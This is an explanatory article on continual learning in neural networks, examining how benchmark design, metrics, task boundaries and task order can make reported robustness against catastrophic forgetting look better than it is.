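# Continual learning under task-distribution shift: why benchmark results may overstate robustness

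## What continual learning is and how it is usually tested

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream, meaning data whose distribution changes over time. The model has to learn from new data without overwriting what it already knows. Developers usually train neural networks differently. They collect a dataset, shuffle it, train on it over many passes and then leave the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. When new data arrive, they tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on the old and new data together, because training on the new data alone damages the model.

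Retraining on all the data is expensive and sometimes impossible. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a diagnostic system that one hospital trains on its own patients and a second hospital then refines on different ones. The first hospital is not allowed to share its data, so the second cannot retrain on both sets of patients. It needs a model that learns from the new patients and can still diagnose the old ones.

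In continual learning, the stream is the data in the order the learner receives it. A task is a segment of the stream that the experimenter treats as one unit, such as a group of classes or a period of time, and a task boundary is the point where one task ends and the next begins. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) stress in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a stream has no boundaries of its own, so somebody has to draw them. Task order is the sequence in which the experimenter presents a given set of tasks. Stability is the ability to retain what was learned, and plasticity is the ability to keep learning new things. Robustness means retention and adaptation that hold up when the order, kind, size or timing of the changes differs from what the experimenter tested.

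Researchers usually rank methods by their scores on a few fixed sequences of tasks. A high score shows that a method performed well on those sequences. How strongly it also indicates robustness, as defined above, depends on what the tests contain and what the scores don't measure.

### Why a network loses earlier skills

Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower its loss, a measure of its error on the current batch of examples. If those examples all come from task 2, the loss does not measure error on task 1. The updates then move the parameters towards values that suit task 2, and probably away from those that suited task 1.

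In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small updates made while learning a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found otherwise. They trained simple networks on one set of data after another, and even a little training on the new set caused drastic forgetting of the old one, much worse than anything seen in people. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic", and the term is still used. Van de Ven and colleagues add that the same network learns both tasks perfectly well when the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting comes from the order of the data rather than a lack of capacity.

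Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, put the point formally. The learner ought to minimise the sum of its expected losses over all tasks so far, but it has little or no access to the old data, so it cannot compute most of that sum. Every remedy supplies some substitute for the missing terms. None comes free, because a network that held its parameters perfectly still would forget nothing and learn nothing, a tension known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. (Long training on successive tasks can also wear down plasticity itself.)

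### The main remedies

One family of methods adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known example, minimises

loss on the new task + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ′)²

where θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ′ is its value at the end of the previous task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance. EWC takes that estimate from the Fisher information, in practice the average squared gradient, which indicates how sharply the network's output would respond if the parameter moved. The weight λ sets the balance between keeping and learning. The weak spot is Fᵢ. It comes from an approximation that holds only near the old parameter values, and after many tasks the network may have travelled a long way from them.

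Replay retrains the network on stored or generated examples of earlier tasks while it learns the new one, adding the loss on the old examples to the loss on the current ones. This directly approximates interleaved training. Fairly small amounts of old data can be enough, because keeping a skill usually takes less training than acquiring it. Replay requires extra storage and computation, and in the hospital's case storing records would defeat the purpose. A generative model can replace the records if a good one can be trained. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) use stored examples differently in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Before each update, their method checks whether the step would raise the loss on any earlier task's examples, and if so, it substitutes the nearest step that would not.

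The remaining family gives different tasks different parameters. At the extreme, each task has its own network, so tasks can neither interfere with nor help one another, and someone must know which network to use. Milder versions share most of the network and give each task its own output layer, or "head", or add new components for new tasks and freeze the old ones. Much recent work freezes a large vision model pre-trained on millions of images and trains only small sets of extra input vectors called prompts. The method in *Hierarchical Prompts for Rehearsal-free Continual Learning* (2024), for example, stores prompts and a matching key for every task, so that the system can select prompts for a test image without a task label. Training cannot overwrite the frozen weights, but errors can still come from the choice of prompts and from the final classifier, which has to keep learning new classes.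 Li and colleagues describe a general shift in research from learning from scratch towards adapting pre-trained knowledge.

### What the learner knows at test time

Two experiments can use the same images in the same order and still differ greatly in difficulty. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts experiments by whether the learner is told at test time which task an example belongs to. Its running example is Split MNIST, which divides a standard collection of handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

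In the task-incremental setting, the learner is told which task each image belongs to and chooses only among that task's outputs. If the image comes from the first pair of digits, for example, it only has to choose between 0 and 1. In the domain-incremental setting, the possible outputs stay the same while the inputs change, and the learner gets no task label. It might have to call each digit even or odd without being told which pair the digit came from. A car that learns to drive in sunshine and later in snow faces a problem of this kind. In the class-incremental setting, each task brings new classes, and the learner must choose among all the classes so far, ten of them by the end of Split MNIST. It therefore has to tell a 1 from a 7 even though the two never appeared in the same task.

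*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measured how much task labels improve accuracy. On Split MNIST, a weight-penalty method called path integral averaged 99.3% over the five tasks with labels and 57.6% without them. On a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 73.2% to 22.8%. Even a network with no protection against forgetting reached 90.3% on the digits when it had the labels, which suggests that the labelled test is easy. Some of the drop on the digits occurs because the network must choose among ten digits instead of two, which lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 10%. Still, success in task-incremental learning, where labels are supplied, is weak evidence of how a method will perform without them. When labels are available, using a separate network for each task would eliminate forgetting, so the more interesting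 question is whether learning one task helps with another, and with what trade-offs.

### Three standard benchmarks

Split CIFAR-100 divides the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into separate tasks, most commonly ten tasks of ten classes. The dataset has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 500 training and 100 test images in each class. However, quite different tests share the name Split CIFAR-100. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used twenty tasks of five classes, let the learner see each example only once, and gave every task its own final classifier. Another version uses ten tasks, many passes over each task, and a single classifier for all of them.

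Permuted MNIST uses all ten digits in every task but scrambles their pixels. The experimenter picks one random rearrangement of pixel positions for each task and applies it to every image in that task, though the first task often uses the original images. Farquhar and Gal describe a version with ten tasks, and twenty is also common. A scrambled 3 is still labeled 3, so every task has the same ten output classes. To a human, images from different tasks look nothing alike.

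*DualPrompt* (2022), one of the prompt methods, introduced Split ImageNet-R. The benchmark uses ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 pictures of 200 object classes from ImageNet, a photographic dataset on which developers commonly pre-train vision models. ImageNet-R shows the objects as paintings, sculptures, embroidery and the like. *DualPrompt* divided the classes at random into ten tasks of twenty, with 24,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) added versions with five tasks of forty classes and twenty tasks of ten. The change of style was meant to make the test fairer, because a model pre-trained on ImageNet has a head start on any benchmark made of ImageNet photographs. It reduces that head start but is unlikely to remove it, since pre-training already included all 200 classes.

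In their usual form, all three benchmarks switch abruptly between tasks of equal size, and each task appears only once. None contains concept drift, a change in what is true of inputs or classes already seen, which would make some earlier knowledge wrong, so perfect memory is always an advantage. This design is a reasonable way to isolate forgetting, but it covers only a narrow range of the ways data change.

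### The accuracy matrix

After each task the experimenter tests the learner on every task so far and enters the results in a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. With T tasks, the last row holds the final accuracies and the diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after the learner has finished it. The headline number is nearly always the average final accuracy:

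A = (1/T) · Σⱼ R(T, j), over all tasks j from 1 to T

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato paired it with backward transfer, the average change on earlier tasks between the moment of learning and the end:

B = (1/(T−1)) · Σⱼ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], over j from 1 to T−1

A negative value means loss. Chaudhry and colleagues preferred to measure forgetting from the best value that a task had ever reached before the last one:

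F = (1/(T−1)) · Σⱼ [maxᵢ R(i, j) − R(T, j)], over j from 1 to T−1 and i from j to T−1

Backward transfer and forgetting differ when a later task first improves accuracy on an earlier one. In their example, accuracy on task 1 goes from 70% to 80%, then 60%, then 50%. Backward transfer for that task is −20 points, measured from the initial 70%, and forgetting is 30 points, measured from the 80% peak.

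Now take two constructed learners on three tasks, with accuracies in percent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A, after task 1 | 90 | | |
| Learner A, after task 2 | 70 | 88 | |
| Learner A, after task 3 | 60 | 75 | 92 |
| Learner B, after task 1 | 78 | | |
| Learner B, after task 2 | 77 | 77 | |
| Learner B, after task 3 | 76 | 76 | 75 |

Both last rows sum to 227, so both learners have an average final accuracy of 75.7%. Learner A has forgotten 90 − 60 = 30 points of task 1 and 88 − 75 = 13 points of task 2, a mean of 21.5. Learner B has forgotten 2 points and 1 point, a mean of 1.5. Backward transfer is −21.5 for A and −1.5 for B, the negative of mean forgetting, because neither learner ever improved on an old task.

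The means are equal because A learns each task much better initially, with a diagonal average of 90% against 76.7% for B. In general, average final accuracy equals the diagonal average plus (T−1)/T times backward transfer, so a method can reach the same score by learning each task well or by retaining more of what it learned. Which learner is preferable depends on the use. A's forgetting would be alarming for the hospital, but B's 75% on the newest task might be the bigger problem for a system that mostly handles recent data. If A kept losing old tasks at this rate over a longer stream, B would end up with the higher average, but three tasks are too few to tell whether that would happen.

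Some papers also average the accuracy over all stages, so that early performance counts. *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2024) reports both this average and the accuracy after the last task. For the constructed learners, the average over stages is 81.6% for A and 76.9% for B, so A, which forgets more, leads by almost five points instead of tying with B.

A low forgetting score can also mislead, because a learner can't forget a skill it never acquired. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added intransigence, which is a reference network's accuracy on a new task minus the continual learner's accuracy just after training on that task. The reference network is trained on all the data together. *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), a survey, found that plain training with no protection against forgetting did best on this measure, as one would expect if penalties reduce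 plasticity. In an extreme case from the digit experiments, EWC run on Split MNIST without task labels showed mean forgetting of only 8 points, but its accuracy on the fifth task was 77 points below the reference, and its average accuracy was 55.8%. Farquhar and Gal also ran EWC on those five pairs without labels and saw the opposite failure, with a network that classified the latest pair correctly but had lost the rest. The two teams used different variants of EWC and different penalty weights, but both results are reported as EWC on Split MNIST.

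### Four senses of overstatement

Since early in the current wave of research, critics have said that such tests overstate how well methods perform. In 2018 Farquhar and Gal argued that the field was moving to harder datasets while keeping flawed experimental designs. They asked for tests with more than two tasks, later tasks similar enough to earlier ones to cause confusion, a shared set of outputs, no task labels at test time, and no unrestricted retraining on old tasks. They wrote that no weight-penalty method had yet succeeded on a test that met all five conditions. But results can be overstated in several senses, and evidence for one may not support the others.

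The simplest form of overstatement is an inflated mean, where a method's average score is higher than it would be under the conditions of use. The fall from 99.3% to 57.6% without task labels is a clear example. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of current practice, including the many passes it allows over each task's data. An inflated mean can be harmless if the goal is only to pick the better of two methods. On CIFAR-100, the method that Chaudhry and colleagues proposed came first both with task labels, at 74.2%, and without them, at 34.0%, although in the test without labels it and its closest rivals had 25 stored examples per class.

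A ranking that changes between benchmarks is more serious for anyone choosing a method, because it can lead them to the wrong one. Farquhar and Gal compared variational continual learning, a Bayesian relative of EWC, with a version that dropped the accumulated penalty and relied on a few stored examples from each task. On Permuted MNIST, the penalty alone did well, while the stored examples alone did worse, even with 200 per task. On Split MNIST without task labels, the penalty alone retained only the latest task, and 40 stored examples per task seemed to account for everything the combined method retained.

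Their explanation is that when a new digit looks like an old one, the network makes a confident wrong prediction, which produces a corrective gradient large enough to outweigh the penalty. Permuted digits look like nothing the network has seen, so its predictions are uncertain and the gradients are small. Early in the second task, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.453 on permuted digits and 0.003 on split ones. Large gradients cannot be the full explanation, because multiplying the penalty by 10, 100 or 1,000 on the split digits brought no significant improvement. They concluded that the penalty must also be pushing in the wrong direction. Departing from their five conditions did not always hide a weakness, since the penalty methods still did badly when the learners cycled through all the tasks five times. The evidence comes from small networks trained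 on simple images, so it shows that a reversal can happen, but not how common reversals are among today's methods.

An accurate mean can also hide a wide spread. Learners A and B both average 75.7%, but A's accuracy on individual tasks is as low as 60% and as high as 92%, while B's stays between 75% and 76%. Similarly, when a paper averages over several runs or task orders, the mean can hide bad ones that a user may encounter. It is a mistake to treat either kind of average as a guarantee for a single task, run or task order.

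Finally, benchmarks leave some things unmeasured. A matrix with one row per task doesn't show performance in the hours or batches just after a shift, and a benchmark without concept drift doesn't test whether a model can unlearn a fact that has become false. Results often omit computing time too, so the most accurate method may take longer than a user has. Farquhar and Gal did report the time for their own replay method, which trains a generative model for each digit and was the clear winner on the single-headed digits. It took about 52 minutes, including the generators, against 7 for the variational method with stored examples. A shorter run took about 10 minutes and scored 90% instead of 96%, still ahead of the variational method.

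## Deciding where one task ends and the next begins

The accuracy matrix has a row and a column for every task, so someone has to decide where the tasks begin and end before filling it in. Split MNIST has these boundaries built into its design. When data arrive over time, as network traffic does, the experimenter chooses the boundaries, and that choice can change the forgetting score even when it has no effect on the learner.

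Suppose a learner trains on four weeks of data, updating on each batch as it arrives, with no information about task boundaries. At the end of each week, we test it on held-out examples from every week so far. The accuracies, in percent, are invented for this example.

| Tested after | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 90 | | | |
| Week 2 | 70 | 90 | | |
| Week 3 | 65 | 75 | 90 | |
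| Week 4 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 90 |

Here are the scores of this one run under four ways of dividing it.

| Tasks | Mean forgetting | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks of one week | 23.3 | 72.5 |
| Two tasks of two weeks | 15.0 | 72.5 |
| Week 1, then weeks 2 to 4 | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| Weeks 1 to 3, then week 4 | 10.0 | 78.3 |

The learner gives the same answers on every test example in all four cases. With two-week tasks, the drop in week 1 accuracy from 90% to 70% is not measured, because it happens before the first task is first tested. Average final accuracy is the same for both equal divisions but changes for the unequal ones, because a mean over tasks gives a single week as much weight as a block of three. An experimenter could get a low forgetting score by choosing the division in the last row, without changing the model.

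### Stream, boundaries and learner

Korte and colleagues separate three things that a forgetting score mixes together: the data stream, its division into tasks, and the learner trained on it. Words like "similarity" and "change" mean something different for each. In the stream, change is drift, whose speed can vary over time. Dividing the stream turns that drift into jumps between neighbouring tasks and change within each task. For the learner, change is how far training moves its internal state. A finding that similar tasks cause more forgetting could therefore be about the data or about how someone divided it into tasks.

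They also argue that no single level of detail is correct for defining a task. The same behaviour could reasonably be treated as locomotion, running or extending a leg. Some methods locate boundaries automatically, but someone still has to choose the criterion, and different criteria produce different boundaries in the same stream.

The experiments use a stream with fully controlled drift. A small "teacher" network with 1,474 parameters maps ten input numbers to two outputs, and its parameters move along a smooth path. A larger "student" network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, with no protection against forgetting. Each experiment divides the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and splits 10,000 training examples equally among them, giving 2,000, 1,000 or 200 per task. The total number of updates is the same in each case. The experiments measure the student's error on every task at the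 end of the stream, averaged over five random initialisations.

Dividing the path into more tasks changed which parts of it the student retained. Its error was higher on regions unlike the final task and lower on regions similar to it, even those it had seen much earlier. Presenting the 50 tasks in reverse order flipped this pattern, and shuffling them removed any relation between a region's place on the path and how well the student retained it. When the teacher changed more over the same 50 tasks, final error rose on all of them. In a separate test, changing only the teacher's output layer caused more forgetting than changing its input or hidden layers.

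These results appear as curves, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. The first result is also hard to attribute to boundaries alone. The teacher is fixed at one point on the path within each task, so the student learns from five versions of the teacher with 5 tasks and from fifty with 50. The finer division therefore supplies examples that the coarser one never contained. The results also include only the final error, not the error just after learning, which a forgetting score would subtract. The experiment shows that dividing one trajectory into tasks in different ways changes what a network has learned by the end, but it can't show how much of that change comes from the position of the boundaries.

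### When a boundary changes the training

Korte and colleagues predict that if nothing in the training procedure depends on the task boundaries, redrawing them will change only measures like forgetting and transfer, not the loss or accuracy on each example. The four-week learner above is an example. An experimenter who saves such a learner's test results at regular intervals can rescore one run under many different boundaries with almost no extra work.

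Many methods use the boundaries during training, so they have to be retrained if the boundaries change. EWC, as Chaudhry and colleagues describe it, computes its importance estimates in an additional pass over each task's data when training on that task ends. Moving the boundary changes both those estimates and the parameter values that the penalty preserves. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) records the old network's responses to the new data at the start of each task and penalises the network for departing from them, so the boundary determines which version of the network is the reference. Networks with separate output layers use the boundaries to select which layer to train.

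Korte and colleagues call replay the strongest case, because the placement of task boundaries determines which examples enter and leave the memory, but this is true of only some replay methods. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) notes which of the main methods need boundaries during training. Replay does not need them if it fills its memory by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the memory, wherever the tasks begin. The method in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) also uses reservoir sampling once its memory is full. Boundaries do matter for replay methods that choose representative examples after each task or record the network's outputs at that point.

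Weight penalties can also be made less dependent on declared tasks. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) recomputed EWC's importance estimates every 10,000 steps instead of at the end of a task. This removes the need to know the boundaries, but an episode in its simulated environment also lasted 10,000 steps, so the schedule still divides training into episode-length segments. Any method that makes several passes over each task before moving on also depends somewhat on the boundaries, because they determine which data it repeats together.

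Even when training does not use task boundaries, researchers must still decide when to measure performance. Buzzega and colleagues built a test, MNIST-360, that presents a sequence of slowly rotating digit pairs without signaling to the learner when the pair changes. Because there were no boundaries to test at, they evaluated the methods only once, after training.

In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting without reference to tasks. They treat a learner's state as a set of predictions about future data, and forgetting as a loss of consistency in those predictions when the learner updates. Experimenters can compute this measure throughout training. For a small network learning one class after another, it rose sharply at the task boundary, which is reassuring because the data changed there. But the measure deliberately ignores whether the predictions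 are correct. A learner that keeps making outdated predictions has not forgotten in this sense, so experimenters would still need to measure accuracy or error as well.

### Forty weeks of network traffic

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested the effect of moving task boundaries on real data. They took 40 weeks of traffic records from a Czech university internet provider and kept the 100 addresses with the densest records. They trained a small transformer to predict one feature, average duration, ten minutes ahead from the previous two days of data. They divided the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gave roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so in all three versions each task starts two days later in the week than the one before. The stream, model and training budget stayed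 the same.

They compared plain fine-tuning, experience replay, EWC and LwF. Because the model predicts a number, they used mean squared error instead of accuracy. They also reversed the subtractions, so positive forgetting still means worse performance and positive backward transfer still means improvement. The table gives all figures multiplied by 1,000, in the order 9, 30 and 44 days.

| Method | Average error | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
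|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 |
| Replay | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 |
| LwF | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 |

With 9-day or 30-day tasks, fine-tuning forgets almost nothing, and only LwF has a lower average error, by a trivial margin. Someone who tested only these lengths would probably conclude that this stream needs no protection against forgetting. But with 44-day tasks, fine-tuning has a forgetting score of 5.71, and its error is about 13% higher than EWC's. Replay has the best backward transfer of the four methods with 9-day tasks, but its backward transfer is negative with 44-day tasks.

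EWC goes from the worst average error at 9 days to the best at 44. This result is fragile because EWC leads LwF by only 0.09 at 44 days, and Filat and colleagues report no spread over random seeds. The other three methods keep the same order under every cut, with LwF ahead of fine-tuning and fine-tuning ahead of replay. The widening gap between fine-tuning and the two penalty methods looks more substantial than the change in first place.

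The jump in error at 44 days does not prove that longer tasks are harder, because the columns use different scales and cannot be compared directly. The experimenters divided the target in each task by its highest value in that task's training data, and they drew the test points from within each task. Moving the task boundaries therefore changes both the scale of the errors and the test points. A longer window will usually contain a higher maximum, which should make errors look smaller, so the scaling does not obviously explain the jump.

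Comparing forgetting with average error in the same column is safer. For fine-tuning, forgetting is about 0.6% of the average error at 9 days and 19% at 44 days. A single change of units could not produce that difference. However, the 44-day average covers only about five earlier tasks, so one bad task could account for most of it.

Whether the 9-day test overstates the robustness of fine-tuning depends on how people will use the model. If an operator will retrain it once a month, 30-day tasks are the natural choice because they match that schedule. If nobody knows the schedule, results from only one way of dividing the data into tasks are weak evidence for or against robustness.

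### Moving a boundary by one day

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to compare cuts before training a model. They measure how far the data in each task differ from the data in the next one, and call the collection of these distances the plasticity profile. The stability profile collects the distances between tasks that are further apart. For the distance itself they use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the values of one distribution, on average, to turn it into the other. The overall distance between two cuts is

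D = √(½ · P² + ½ · S²)

where P is the distance between their plasticity profiles and S the distance between their stability profiles. Boundary-profile sensitivity (BPS) is the average D between a cut and copies of it in which every internal boundary has moved at random by up to one day. A high value means that small moves make a large difference to the sequence of tasks.

Abrupt changes are one source of sensitivity to where task boundaries are placed. For example, suppose a quantity stays at 0 for ten days, at 10 for the next ten and at 0 for the last ten, with boundaries after days 10 and 20. Neighbouring tasks are 10 apart, and the first and third are identical. Moving both boundaries one day later gives the first task a day at 10 and the second a day at 0. The distances between neighbours fall to 8.1 and 9.0, and the distance between the first and third tasks rises to 0.9. If P and S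 are also Wasserstein distances, D is 1.21. If the quantity had instead risen steadily by one a day, neighbouring tasks would also have started 10 apart, but the same move would have given a D of only 0.35.

The effect on the scores can be much larger. One example is a learner with no memory, which always predicts the last value it saw and is scored by average absolute error. When the task boundaries coincide with the jumps, its error on the second task rises from 0 on day 20 to 10 at the end, and its final error on the first task is 0. Mean forgetting is 5 and backward transfer is −5.

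With the boundaries one day later, the first test of the second task falls on day 21, when the learner has already gone back to predicting 0. Its error on that task is 9 both on day 21 and at the end, while its error on the first task drops from 9.1 on day 11 to 0.9. Mean forgetting is now 0 and backward transfer is +4.1, which are excellent scores even though the learner retains nothing. Moving the boundaries does not change its predictions on any day, and its average final error barely changes, from 3.33 to 3.30. A test just after a change can miss the loss because it uses the already damaged performance as the starting point.

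On the traffic data, BPS averaged 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, and the spread across addresses was about as large as the averages. Moving every task boundary two days later gave the same ranking, with averages of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05. Filat and colleagues conclude that short tasks are more fragile. But a day is 11% of a 9-day task and 2% of a 44-day one, so short tasks should come out worse on most streams.

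The profiles also don't explain the scores very well. The 30-day and 44-day cuts are the most alike, with an average D of 0.75, compared with 0.85 between 9 and 30 days and 1.19 between 9 and 44. Yet the big changes in error and forgetting come between 30 and 44 days, and fine-tuning forgets most on the cut with the lowest BPS. This doesn't contradict BPS, which was designed to detect sensitivity to small boundary moves. Testing whether it predicts unstable scores would require training models on the shifted boundaries, but Filat and colleagues report scores only for the original ones. For now, BPS is a quick warning sign, and it is too early to treat a low value as proof of reliability.

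### When the tasks themselves change

The largest reported effect of dividing the same dataset differently comes from a comparison that changes far more than the task boundaries. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, Jhajj and Lin (2025) trained a model to fill in missing links in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts in which a relation links two entities, such as a person and a place of birth. The model learned from 272,115 facts covering 237 relations. In one version, they assigned whole relations to four tasks, about 59 to each, so every task introduced relations that the others lacked. In the other, they shuffled all the facts and split them into four equal parts, which left most relations present in every task.

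Performance is measured by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's list. Over five random seeds, forgetting under plain training was 12.62 points when tasks were split by relation and 2.81 when they were split at random. This is the 9.8-point difference that later work cites. Some difference is expected, because a random split removes nearly all the shift between tasks.

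With EWC, the model forgot 6.85 points in the relation-based version and 5.08 in the random one. Jhajj and Lin take this gap, which is narrower than with plain training, as a sign that an effective method can cope with different task constructions. But compared with plain training, EWC cut forgetting nearly in half in the relation-based version and increased it by about 80% in the random one, so whether it helped depended on how the tasks were built. The experiment used one simple model and one dataset with four tasks. The facts also arrived in a different order in the two versions, so in the terms of Korte and colleagues, both the stream and the cut changed.

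The same confound affects image benchmarks that divide classes into tasks. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes in three ways: alphabetically, in a commonly used random order, and by grouping similar classes. LwF forgot significantly more in the grouped version, where the tasks differed most. The number of classes per task also matters. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) found that every method it compared lost accuracy when the number of tasks rose from 10 to 20, and suggested that many methods implicitly depend on having many classes in each task.

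*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same decline on ImageNet-R with 5, 10 and 20 tasks, but its proposed method outperformed the others in all three settings. Changing the number of tasks can therefore shift every method's score without changing which method ranks first, at least when the best method has a clear lead. A 5-task score would still be a poor guide to accuracy over 20 tasks.

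Some scores hardly change when the task boundaries move. Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to tell vulnerable code from repaired code, using flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2024. They divided the timeline into windows of 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 months and tested each model on the window after the one it had trained on. The average score stayed between 0.651 and 0.667 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed flaws against false alarms and weights both classes equally.

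That range is narrow for such different windows, but it equals the margin by which the best replay method beat the baseline in the two-month version (0.667 to 0.651). Even a mild effect of window length can therefore be as large as the difference between methods. The comparison of windows used a model that restarted from the same pre-trained version each time and had to predict only the next period. Forgetting could vary much more with window length, because it depends on what a model keeps from one window to the next.

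## Choosing which task orders to run

Whoever runs a benchmark must also choose the order of its tasks. Bell and Lawrence (2022) studied this as a separate question in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, which later work cites for the finding that the same tasks can produce very different accuracies in a different order. Users can seldom choose the order. Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026), in *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, give the example of a diagnostic model that has to learn new diseases in whatever order they appear.

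The usual precaution is to shuffle the classes three to five times, train on each shuffle, and report the mean and standard deviation. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites four papers that all use the random seeds 0, 42 and 1993, so those papers probably used the same three shuffles of any dataset they share.

Running three random task orders gives little information about bad cases. Each order has a 90% chance of falling outside the worst tenth, so there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three do.

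| Random orders run | Chance of missing the worst tenth | Chance of missing the worst hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |

It takes 29 orders to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth.

The mean accuracy over three random task orders is unbiased but can be far off. Nag and colleagues report that strong experience replay, a recent replay method, had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over all 120 orders of five tasks, so a mean of three random orders has a standard error of 3.2 points. The standard deviation usually reported for three orders is also too low, by about 28% on average if accuracies are normally distributed, because the formula that Lai and colleagues give for the usual practice divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two.

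### Every sequence of six classes

Lai and colleagues avoided sampling altogether by choosing a problem small enough to run in full. They took six classes from CIFAR-100 and six from ImageNet-R and split each set into three tasks of two. There are 6!/(2!·2!·2!) = 90 ways to do this. They trained each method on all 90 and compared the true range of average final accuracy with the range over the three customary seeds. Some of the results, in percent:

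| Method and dataset | All 90 sequences | Three random sequences |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 12.5 to 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 |
| iCaRL, CIFAR-100 | 36.3 to 53.3 | 43.0 to 43.0 |
| L2P, CIFAR-100 | 71.8 to 92.5 | 83.8 to 87.3 |
| CODA-Prompt, ImageNet-R | 18.7 to 57.8 | 39.0 to 43.9 |
| EASE, CIFAR-100 | 95.3 to 95.8 | 95.5 to 95.5 |
| RanPAC, CIFAR-100 | 98.5 to 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 |

EWC and iCaRL, a replay method, start from an untrained network, while the other four methods adapt a pre-trained one. From the three random orders alone, task order appears to have no effect on iCaRL. EWC's results on those three orders differ by at most 1.3 points, but its true range is 26.5 points.

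Across all 23 combinations of method and dataset, the three random sequences covered a median of 22% of the true range. These seeds were somewhat unlucky, since three draws would cover about a third of the range of ninety draws if accuracies followed a normal curve. Lai and colleagues also write that random sampling tends to overestimate the mean, but that can only be true of these particular draws, because the errors of fresh random draws would average out to zero.

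At the bottom of the table, task order makes almost no difference. Over 90 sequences, EASE's accuracy varies by only three of the 600 test images for the six CIFAR-100 classes, and RanPAC's varies by two. RanPAC probably varies so little because it learns its features early and then mostly collects statistics for each class, which are the same in any order. Three orders are enough for a method like this on a problem like this. But order did affect RanPAC on ImageNet-R, where its accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 96.3%.

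The six-class ranges are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a particular benchmark. On the full CIFAR-100, L2P scored 84.6% on the easiest sequence Lai and colleagues could construct and 81.7% on the hardest, a gap of about 3 points, compared with 21 in the six-class version. EASE's gap instead grew from half a point to 2.6. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, L2P ranged from 59.8% to 76.0%. These ranges cover only constructed sequences, so the true ranges may be wider.

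Six classes can form three pairs in 15 ways, and each set of pairs has 6 possible orders, which gives the 90 sequences. Most of the variety in this experiment therefore comes from how classes are grouped into tasks rather than from task order. The 120 runs of strong experience replay look like a purer test of order. Lai and colleagues collected only one final accuracy per sequence, so their highest and lowest values also include some luck in training. I expect this luck to matter most for networks trained from scratch.

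They take the worst accuracies on ImageNet-R as a sign that task difficulty matters more than method design, but the data don't support this. For the six methods trained from scratch, these accuracies all lie between 10.1% and 12.9%, while guessing among six equally common classes would score about 17%. With all six methods below chance, these scores can't tell us whether one design is better than another.

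### How many orders does a mean need?

Alongside the enumeration, Lai and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to make random sampling hopeless. To estimate the mean accuracy over all sequences to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it asks for a number of random sequences L of at least

L ≥ ln(2|Ω|/δ) / (2ε²)

where |Ω| is the number of possible sequences (the formula leaves out a correction that is negligible here). For 100 classes in ten tasks, |Ω| is about 10⁹². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they arrive at roughly 20,000 sequences.

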